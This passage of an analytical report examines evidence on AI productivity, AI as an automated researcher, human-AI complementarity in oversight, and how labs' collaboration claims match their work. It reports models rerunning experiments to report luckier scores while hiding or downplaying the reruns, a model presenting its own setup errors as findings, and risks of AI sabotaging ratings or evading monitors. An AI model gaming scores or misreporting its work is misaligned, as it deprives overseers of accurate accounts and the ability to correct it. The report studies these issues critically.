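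METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested that AI sped developers up instead. Developers who had been in the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, though either result could have been chance. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because some developers would not join a study that made them work without AI, and others held back the tasks they least wanted to do without it. As AI became more useful, METR found it harder to recruit developers to work without it.

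Two studies from 2026 followed programmers in their ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. It measured pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the program. Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared programmers' activity with the software they eventually released, as described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

 

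The table sets the results of both studies beside Anthropic's own figures.

| Source | What was measured | Level with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filing | Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Over 45 times |
| Demirer and colleagues | Coding activity | Up to 2.8 times |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests per developer | 2 times |
| Demirer and colleagues | Software releases | 1.3 times |
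| Anthropic's August risk report | Speed of AI research | Faster, but probably not 2 times |

The rows come from different groups of people, so the clearest comparison is between the two rows from Demirer and colleagues. Most of the extra activity did not lead to extra releases, and downloads did not rise to match. In the last row, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI but did not yet believe its speed had doubled.

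A large rise in code and a modest rise in research speed are compatible, because AI speeds up only part of the work:

- overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time AI doesn't affect + share it does affect ÷ speed-up of that share)

Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it 45 times faster. The project then goes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 45), or 1.96, times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed, because the other half still goes on waiting for experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to do.

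Some of the extra code may also be worth little. According to a guess in an October 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, programmers whose AI wrote 90 percent of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

A later post on the same blog, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, disputes what such gains would mean for a lab. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about fortyfold for a fourfold gain. The author guesses that fivefold would be enough if staff really worked as though they were five times faster. On that view, a true fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its progress, so the author doubts that the fourfold figure measures anything like working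 speed.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

If people were only slowing the AI down, it should do research just as well without them. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 by asking models to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with SDPO, a recent method devised by people in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and a strong existing method to improve on.

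On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, while Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments and reported the luckier scores, although their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Sol's method also made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from the improper reruns, Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain.

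Such reruns can make a useless method look good. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average by luck alone. Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing and Sol left them out, so the researchers had to check everything themselves.

Newer models that probably knew about SDPO from their training data still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 gave up trying to build it after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out are both obstacles. The standard was demanding, though, because SDPO is a human idea that had already succeeded. Most researchers given the same budget might not have matched it either, and a fairer comparison would have included some of them.

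Epoch also tested models on its own staff's work. In the October edition, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had called Astra the automated research intern he wanted.

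In one task, Astra gave the models it was studying too little space for their answers, so 22 percent of the runs produced none. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A supervisor who missed the mistake would have published a false result, so catching it would have improved the work a great deal.

By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 82 percent, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

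These tests show that the AI's work still needed a person, but Epoch did not measure how good the work was after someone fixed it, or how long the fixes took. If fixing the work takes longer than doing it from scratch, Epoch would do better without the AI. The work that needs a person is also changing. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

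*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents investigated the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who had written those papers judged the results, because they knew the questions best. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. Conference acceptance is a less reliable test of AI papers, because reviewers often disagree and nobody sees how many other AI papers they rejected. However, the study covered only two questions, and the researchers may have preferred approaches that resembled their own.

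### Measured goals and research judgment

AI agents have done much better when researchers could define success exactly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

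A reliable score lets an agent make up for poor judgment with many attempts. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 87 percent. The agent doesn't need to predict which attempt will work, because the score will show it. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean serves the same purpose, which helps explain why AI has been so successful at finding proofs.

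A lab choosing between two research proposals often has no score to compare them by. It may not learn for years which was better, and it may never learn what the rejected one would have found. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on this kind of choice, using 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans.

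Small differences in judgment add up over several choices. Suppose a lab picks one of eight proposals by a knockout tournament, much as Google's Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses. The best proposal must win three rounds. If the judge is right 60 percent of the time, the best proposal wins the tournament with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 22 percent. The probability is 46 percent if the judge is right 77 percent of the time, and 13 percent if coin flips decide each round.

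With only 92 pairs, the model's 60 percent has a margin of error of about ten points, so the model may have done little better than guessing. In a November rerun, Sarah Wang found two newer models near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). But the labels record what experts preferred, and experts can share a mistaken preference, so TASTE might occasionally count a model's correct answer as an error.

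Anthropic reports a result more favourable to AI. It tested Claude's choice of the next step at difficult points in real research sessions, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives scores of 51 percent in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The article describes the test as whether Claude could choose a better step than the researcher, but it describes the scores as how often Claude matched the researcher's judgment. If Claude chose better 64 percent of the time, people were already the weaker partner at those points, but if it only agreed with the researcher that often, the score doesn't show who was right when they disagreed.

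The distinction between measured goals and judgment explains much of this evidence, but not Epoch's test, which asked agents to invent a training method. The test had a clear score, and the agents still failed, partly because they pursued a higher score instead of a better method. Somebody also has to decide what to measure. In the study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, the ten faults were well understood before the agents began. People may therefore contribute most before the work starts, by choosing a goal worth pursuing and a score that is hard to cheat.

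### Human review as a contribution and a bottleneck

People also contribute by checking the AI's work at the end. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per developer doubled, but the share that was later reversed did not rise. This is encouraging, and it may be because reviewers kept catching faults despite the extra work, or because the AI's code had few faults to catch. The reversal rate also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed yet.

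Whether review is worth the time depends on how often it finds faults and how much harm it prevents. Suppose 2 percent of changes contain a serious fault, reviewers catch half of those, and each review takes 30 minutes. A hundred reviews then take 50 hours and catch one fault. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on software that handles payments, but too much for a prototype that its developer will delete next week. Ferrario and colleagues recommend this same calculation of net gain.

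AI can take over some of the checking. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that most people he meets at leading labs now code entirely through AI and increasingly have it write the tests and check the code (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 455*). This removes a bottleneck, but an AI checker may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, a bias that would make them less reliable reviewers.

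People can directly check only a small share of what Anthropic's agents do. According to IT之家, an automated monitor examined over a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. Another monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people review only the 50 or so most urgent. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour rather than bad research, and staff also supervise their own agents. But at this scale, human supervision mostly means supervising the programs that watch the agents.

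A lab could find out what its human reviewers add by randomly assigning low-risk changes to human review, AI review or both, then counting the missed faults and the hours spent. If human and AI review together caught no more faults than AI review alone, the human reviewers would be a bottleneck for that kind of change. Anthropic already keeps records detailed enough to sort 15,000 tasks by how much Claude did, so it probably has most of the data such a trial would need.

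## What labs say, what they measure and what they build

AI labs also publish statements of their long-term goals. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and promised to make such systems benefit everyone. But the definition describes automation, since AI that met it would do most paid work better than people and largely without them.

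In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals for automating the company's own research: an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might fail to meet them. Pachocki's description of GPT-6 Astra suggests that OpenAI considers the first goal met.

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 to build AI that works with people, instead of concentrating only on fully autonomous systems. Its first product, Tinker, was released that October and lets researchers and developers retrain open models for their own purposes. Tinker gives people more control over a model, but it is a tool for making AI rather than an AI that works alongside them.

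In November 2025, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman announced a plan for "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that serves people and stays within limits they set. Suleyman is promising human control, which Microsoft could deliver without complementarity. For example, a diagnostic system that did better alone than with doctors could still be humanist in his sense if people decided where to use it and could switch it off.

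OpenAI wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that the human role "becomes more important" as AI improves, and that a key part of it will be "deciding what is worth doing". The company also expects AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years.

These two expectations are compatible. Suppose a project takes 10 hours of deciding and 90 hours of carrying out the decisions, and AI cuts the 90 hours to 2. Deciding then takes up 83 percent of the time, up from 10 percent, and everything else waits for the person deciding. The human role has become more important in that sense, but this would be true even if the AI would have made better decisions. To find out whether people improve the work, OpenAI would have to compare projects that people direct with projects that AI directs.

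### What Anthropic's usage reports count

Anthropic has published data on how people use Claude since February 2025, in a series called the Economic Index. It sorts conversations into five types and groups these under two headings that this report has used in another sense:

- automation: the user hands over a task with little further input, or only passes back corrections
- augmentation: the user works on a task with Claude over several turns, asks it to check something, or asks it to explain something

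These labels describe how a person took part, not how good the result was. If an accountant hands Claude a spreadsheet and gets back better work than they could have done alone, the exchange would count as automation, even though Claude has augmented the accountant in the sense defined earlier. An exchange in which a student asks for an explanation and learns nothing would count as augmentation.

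The table shows the shares for Claude.ai, the chat service, and for the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. A few conversations fit neither heading.

| Sample | Claude.ai, augmentation | Claude.ai, automation | API, automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | Not reported |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | Most use |

The API figure comes from Anthropic's September 2025 report, the first to cover business use. The Claude.ai figures come from Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (January 2026), which gives the November shares and the changes since August. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (March 2026) reports that augmentation had risen slightly further on Claude.ai by February, and that automation had fallen sharply in the API.

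Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) began its coverage of the first of these reports with the reassuring news that people used AI more as a collaborator than as an autonomous helper. Six months later, automation was slightly more common than collaboration on Claude.ai, but three months after that it was less common again. Anthropic thinks the underlying trend is still towards automation and that the August figures exaggerated its speed. It suggests that new features, such as memory between conversations, may have encouraged people to work more closely with Claude.

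The split on Claude.ai can also stay the same while people delegate more overall, because coding has been moving from the chat service to more automated products. Suppose 52 of 100 chat conversations are augmentation. Then 20 coding conversations, 10 of them augmentation, move to Claude Code, where people delegate all of them. On the chat service, 42 of the remaining 80 conversations are augmentation, or 52.5 percent, but the share across all 100 has fallen to 42 percent.

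Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that people delegate more to Claude in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat products. When people wrote a blog post or article in the chat products, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session had one human prompt. Across all kinds of output, Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy 0.37 points higher in Claude Code on a five-point scale, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating the same tasks more fully. A gap remained when both products ran the same model. People who want to delegate may choose Claude Code, but the comparison suggests that a lab influences how people work with its AI through the products it builds.

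None of these shares can show what happens to jobs. If AI lets two people do the work of three, it has augmented both, but their employer may need one person fewer. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. They often got the most value from reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that a smaller share of Anthropic's own openings are now for junior technical staff.

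### DeepMind's research on overseeing AI

Google DeepMind has compared a human-AI team with the AI alone, a comparison missing from the usage reports. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) treats complementarity as a goal for amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise other AI.

The researchers tested this on fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users, and had careful raters establish which were accurate. They then built an AI checker that works as follows:

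1. It splits a sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web and picks out quotations that bear on each claim.
3. It judges the claims and then the whole sentence.
4. It does all this 50 times. Its answer is the most common verdict, and its confidence is the share of usable attempts that reached that verdict.

The researchers also recruited 475 people online to check the sentences without AI. A program then combined the two sets of answers. It kept the AI's verdict when the AI's confidence was above 62 percent, and otherwise used the majority vote of the human raters.

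| Who checked the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, individually | 75.1% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people checking its uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The fourth row shows complementarity even though the AI was clearly the stronger partner. Only 280 sentences, or 14.6 percent, went to people. On those, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the human majority 71.3 percent:

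- gain = share sent to people × (people's accuracy on that share − AI's accuracy on it)
- gain = 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

The method works because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and because the cases that were hard for the AI were much easier for people. Nobody had to decide when to override the AI, a judgement people made badly in many of the earlier experiments. However, the researchers picked the 62 percent threshold because it did well on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

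Next, Jain and colleagues tested nine displays to help people with the uncertain cases, ranging from bare search results to the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence. The only one that raised accuracy significantly showed people the search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent without help. When the AI was wrong, the evidence did not reduce their accuracy. Displays that added the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people even more when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

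Showing raters evidence no longer helped in a later round, when they had more practice and their accuracy without help had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Passing uncertain cases to people still beat the AI alone, but showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues call complementarity "a moving target". A lab that took it as a goal would therefore have to keep running such tests as its model and raters changed.

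### Two attempts to extend the result

Rishub Jain, who led the DeepMind study with Sophie Bridgers, has since led two broader projects outside the company. Those projects show that the result is hard to repeat on other tasks.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used fact-checking questions as well as questions about science, long documents and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini by itself answered 68.9 percent correctly, and accuracy rose to 69.3 percent when a program sent some questions to people. The possible gain was limited because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions. The model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, so the program could not use it to choose which questions to pass on.

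Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave people and AI 3,957 items related to oversight, such as spotting a deceptive answer or an unsafe plan. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3 percent of the items, and the majority answer from three people was right on 62.5 percent. On 12.7 percent of all items, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have scored 78 percent. The researchers tried 260 ways of setting up the choice, and even with the best rule for each, the combination scored on average 0.3 points below the better single source.

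When people saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with a short reason for each, their overall accuracy was about the same as without this help (61.7 versus 62.5 percent). But on the items Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6 percent with the help and 36.7 percent without it. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7 percent of items, so a perfect method of choosing between the person's answer and Sonnet's could add at most about 7 points to Sonnet's accuracy with the help, compared with 12.7 without it. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared the conditions without establishing that the help caused the difference.

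In the same study, Sonnet's errors overlapped more with those of Google's Gemini than with people's, so a second opinion from a person was potentially more useful than one from another AI. But the researchers chose tasks on which AI still made many mistakes, and excluded some because AI was already close to perfect on them. The 12.7 percent therefore measures what people might add on tasks that are difficult for AI.

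### Publicity and the word "collaboration"

One reason to suspect that labs talk about collaboration for publicity is that people want to hear about it. For its June report, Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half described some version of working with AI on things that feel meaningful or having careers that still matter. More than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60 percent chance of losing their job within a year. These users are Anthropic's customers, though they are not typical of the public. A company with such customers would benefit from talking about partnership regardless of what it was building.

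OpenAI's statements have also become gentler. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the principles the company published that year as more personal and conciliatory than its Charter, with less emphasis on AGI and a clear aim of calming fears about it. This change is weak evidence about motive, because a company that had sincerely changed its mind would also change its tone.

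What labs measure is better evidence than what they say, and they mostly measure AI alone. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) describes the usual approach as a "black box", in which developers score the final output and give little weight to whether a person could follow or join in the steps. Microsoft's diagnostic studies fit this description, as do the mathematical results that labs announced in 2026. A lab that judges every new model by how well it performs alone will tend to get models that are good at working alone, even if nobody there intends to replace people.

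Sarkar (2023) argues in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* that AI is a tool, and that nobody speaks of a carpenter collaborating with a hammer. Sarkar also objects that the word "collaboration" hides the workers who label the examples an AI system learns from, often in poor countries and for very low pay. Calling the system a collaborator credits it with their work. On this view, users are really collaborating with other people, most of whom they never see.

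Sarkar thinks the word "collaboration" came from a wish to support people, in response to fears that machines would replace them, and he does not accuse those who use it of bad faith. But he adds that academics, companies and the media all gain from presenting AI as something grander than a tool. The comparison of AI to a hammer was easier to accept in 2023 than it is now that agents work for hours without instructions. The point about credit, however, does not depend on what AI can do. A radiologist's AI assistant might achieve complementarity in a three-arm test even though much of its skill comes from other radiologists, whom nobody names.

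### Reasons a lab might mean it

Labs have commercial reasons to pursue both collaboration and automation. A company that runs a chat service needs people to find it worth opening every day, so it has reason to make the service helpful to them. A company that sells agents to businesses has more reason to make them work without supervision. Anthropic does both, and the share of automation in its usage reports differs accordingly, with automation ahead on Claude.ai and dominant among businesses. Anthropic probably would not have published these figures if the reports were purely publicity.

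Some labs have also paid for research that had little advertising value and wasn't needed to sell a product. DeepMind's Fictitious Co-Play trained an agent specifically to work with people, and DeepMind's oversight study reported that the AI's explanations could mislead people.

Safety gives labs a further reason to keep people involved. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes a plan to use AI to help people evaluate more complex models and monitor complex systems, and in the longer term to have AI suggest new methods of making AI safe. Jain and colleagues give three arguments for human oversight even if AI becomes the better judge overall:

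- People and AI may have different weaknesses, so a model that learns to fool one of them may not fool the other.
- Human values change, and an AI cannot be sure what people want in a new situation without asking them.
- An AI might deliberately sabotage the ratings it gives, and institutions have much more experience of guarding against people who do this.

The second argument is the most durable, because people are right about their own preferences almost by definition. It does not support human involvement in factual matters, such as whether a proof is correct. The third could justify keeping people even if they lowered average accuracy a little, since preventing one act of sabotage might matter more than avoiding many small errors, but people would have to notice the sabotage. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people correctly judged 89.7 percent of detailed unsafe plans without help,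 but only 81.2 or 84.9 percent with help from AI. A lab that keeps people in charge for safety reasons therefore needs to test them with the tools they will use.

### Can labs choose the direction?

Some economists think labs could choose to build more AI that needs people. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argued that AI researchers have concentrated too much on imitating people. When a machine makes workers more capable, they remain necessary and can insist on a share of the gains. When it replaces them, they lose bargaining power, and wealth and influence go to whoever controls the machine. Brynjolfsson called this a trap because people who had lost their economic power would find it hard to change course. He thought researchers, businesses and governments all had too much incentive to automate. For example, the United States taxes wages more heavily than capital.

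The centaur evaluations that Haupt and Brynjolfsson later proposed are meant to change one of these incentives. Developers work hard to climb benchmark rankings, so a benchmark that scored people and AI together would reward developers for building AI that works better with people. Haupt and Brynjolfsson suggest recruiting online workers, holding standing competitions, and running randomised trials that vary one factor, such as the person's training or the model, which could show how much each factor adds. But a team score alone could still reward automation. If the AI were good enough, the person on the winning team might contribute almost nothing, so the rankings would also need to show how the AI scores on its own.

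Unger and Narayanan go further and list technical problems that researchers would have to solve. One is to build "white box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps in a form that a person can change. They imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents learned to write finished programs in machine code that nobody can read. Programmers would have nothing to inspect or improve, and the agents would replace them instead of helping them. Law, medicine and many sciences are closer to that world, because they have no large public record of how people do the work step by step.

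Another problem is speed. People can't have a conversation with a colleague who leaves the room for 20 minutes after every question. Similarly, an agent that works for hours between messages may be very capable, but it encourages people to hand over a whole task and come back later.

Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already collecting detailed records of how people work in order to automate those jobs. A record of how a lawyer drafts a contract could help an agent explain its draft to the lawyer, or help it draft without the lawyer. Building white-box agents might therefore also speed up automation, unless developers design the product so that the lawyer has something useful to add.

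The usual reply to all of this is that competition will decide. Suppose an AI handles an insurance claim for $1 and gets 5 percent of claims wrong. Adding a person costs another $20 and cuts errors to 4 percent. Whether the person is worth paying depends on the cost of an error:

| Cost of one error | AI alone, per claim | Person and AI, per claim |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $1 + $25 = $26 | $21 + $20 = $41 |
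| $5,000 | $1 + $250 = $251 | $21 + $200 = $221 |

The break-even point is $2,000 per error. An insurer that kept people on claims where errors cost less than that would lose business to one that didn't. If the AI made fewer errors alone than with a person, even very costly errors would not justify keeping the person, and only law, customers' preferences or concern about rare disasters could keep them in the job.

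This reply is strong once AI alone is better, but it depends on the team's quality being fixed. In DeepMind's fact-checking study, people improved the results of a stronger AI when a program chose which cases they saw. If better design cut the insurance team's errors from 4 percent to 2 percent, the break-even point would fall from $2,000 to about $667. Labs and governments can influence how much effort goes into such designs, so they have a real choice while people can still improve the results, though that choice narrows as AI improves.

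### A test for a lab's statement

The evidence in earlier sections suggests four questions to ask about any lab that says it wants AI to work with people:

1. What did the statement predict, if anything?
2. Did the lab compare a human-AI team with the AI alone?
3. What did it build or fund?
4. What did it do once the AI alone was ahead?

The table applies them to the main statements. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is there for comparison, because it is openly about automation.

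| Statement | Prediction | Team compared with AI alone? | What the lab built or funded | Once AI alone was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind on Pair Go, 2017 | People using AI will create more than before | No | A Go teaching tool, and later partners for a cooking game | Studied what grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero |
| OpenAI on its Dota 2 bots, 2019 | People and AI will have a promising future together | No | Bots trained only to beat other bots | Trained a stronger team of bots |
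| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | None that is specific | Not for its first product | Tinker | Too early to say |
| DeepMind on oversight, 2025 | People and AI can check facts better than either alone | Yes, 91.3% against 87.7% | Several rounds of experiments with paid raters | Gave people the cases the AI was unsure of |
| OpenAI on research, 2025 | An automated researcher by March 2028 | Not needed for this goal | Models that do more research alone | Too early to say |
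| Microsoft on humanist superintelligence, 2025 | Powerful AI can stay under human control | Not in its diagnostic studies | A panel of simulated doctors | Planned another trial of doctors against AI |
| Anthropic's Amodei on programmers, 2026 | Programmers with AI beat either alone, perhaps briefly | Not in its usage reports | Agents that people direct and review | Too early to say |

DeepMind's oversight research does best, because the lab stated a goal it could fail to meet, tested it with all three arms and reported where the approach stopped working. The research is much narrower than the company's 2017 talk of people and AI creating things together. It was also done mostly by different people from those who ran the Go summit. It is therefore not proof of what the company meant in 2017, since a large company can have a sincere research team and a marketing department that uses the team's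 language.

OpenAI's 2019 statement has the weakest support of the cases here, because the company had not trained its bots to cooperate with people and published no comparison with a team of five bots. This case also gives the most support to the view that labs talk about collaboration for publicity, though OpenAI was open about how it had trained the bots.

Microsoft and Thinking Machines Lab are harder to judge because they have committed to so little. Microsoft could build AI that replaces most doctors and still claim that it serves people. Thinking Machines Lab could help customers build AI that works with people or AI that replaces them. Both could make their aims testable by naming a task on which they expect people to improve on their AI, and a date by which they will measure this.

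### When a forecast turns out to be wrong

In 2017, Silver expected people to create more with AI than ever before. If AI alone later outperforms every human-AI team at some task, anyone who predicted lasting complementarity for that task was wrong. That would not show they were insincere, because a sincere forecaster could have made the same prediction. Nastasio, who had no AI to sell, thought in 2018 that AlphaZero would struggle to beat a chess centaur, a human playing with the help of a chess program.

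A lab's choices can distinguish the two, because sincere and cynical labs would be likely to choose differently. Suppose that 60 percent of labs that sincerely want complementarity would test a human-AI team, and 15 percent of labs that only want good publicity would do so. Someone who starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely should then reason as follows:

- if the lab ran a team test: chance that it is sincere = 60 ÷ (60 + 15) = 80 percent
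- if it ran none: chance that it is sincere = 40 ÷ (40 + 85) = 32 percent

The percentages are invented, but they show why running a test is stronger evidence than failing to run one. If the forecast itself failed, the chance would stay at 50 percent.

A lab that promised complementarity in 2019 and built AI that made people unnecessary in 2026 may have believed its promise for years. Repeating the promise after its own tests had shown that people made the results worse would be more suspicious. This criticism applies less to Amodei's statement than to most, because he said in advance that the centaur phase might be very short. If it ends soon, he will have been right, and Anthropic will have to say what it then wants people to do.

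In *Our principles*, OpenAI promised to update its positions as it learned more and to be open about when, how and why its principles changed. If OpenAI builds its automated researcher and finds that the system does better without human direction than with it, the company could keep that promise by publishing the comparison and withdrawing its claim that the human role grows as AI improves.
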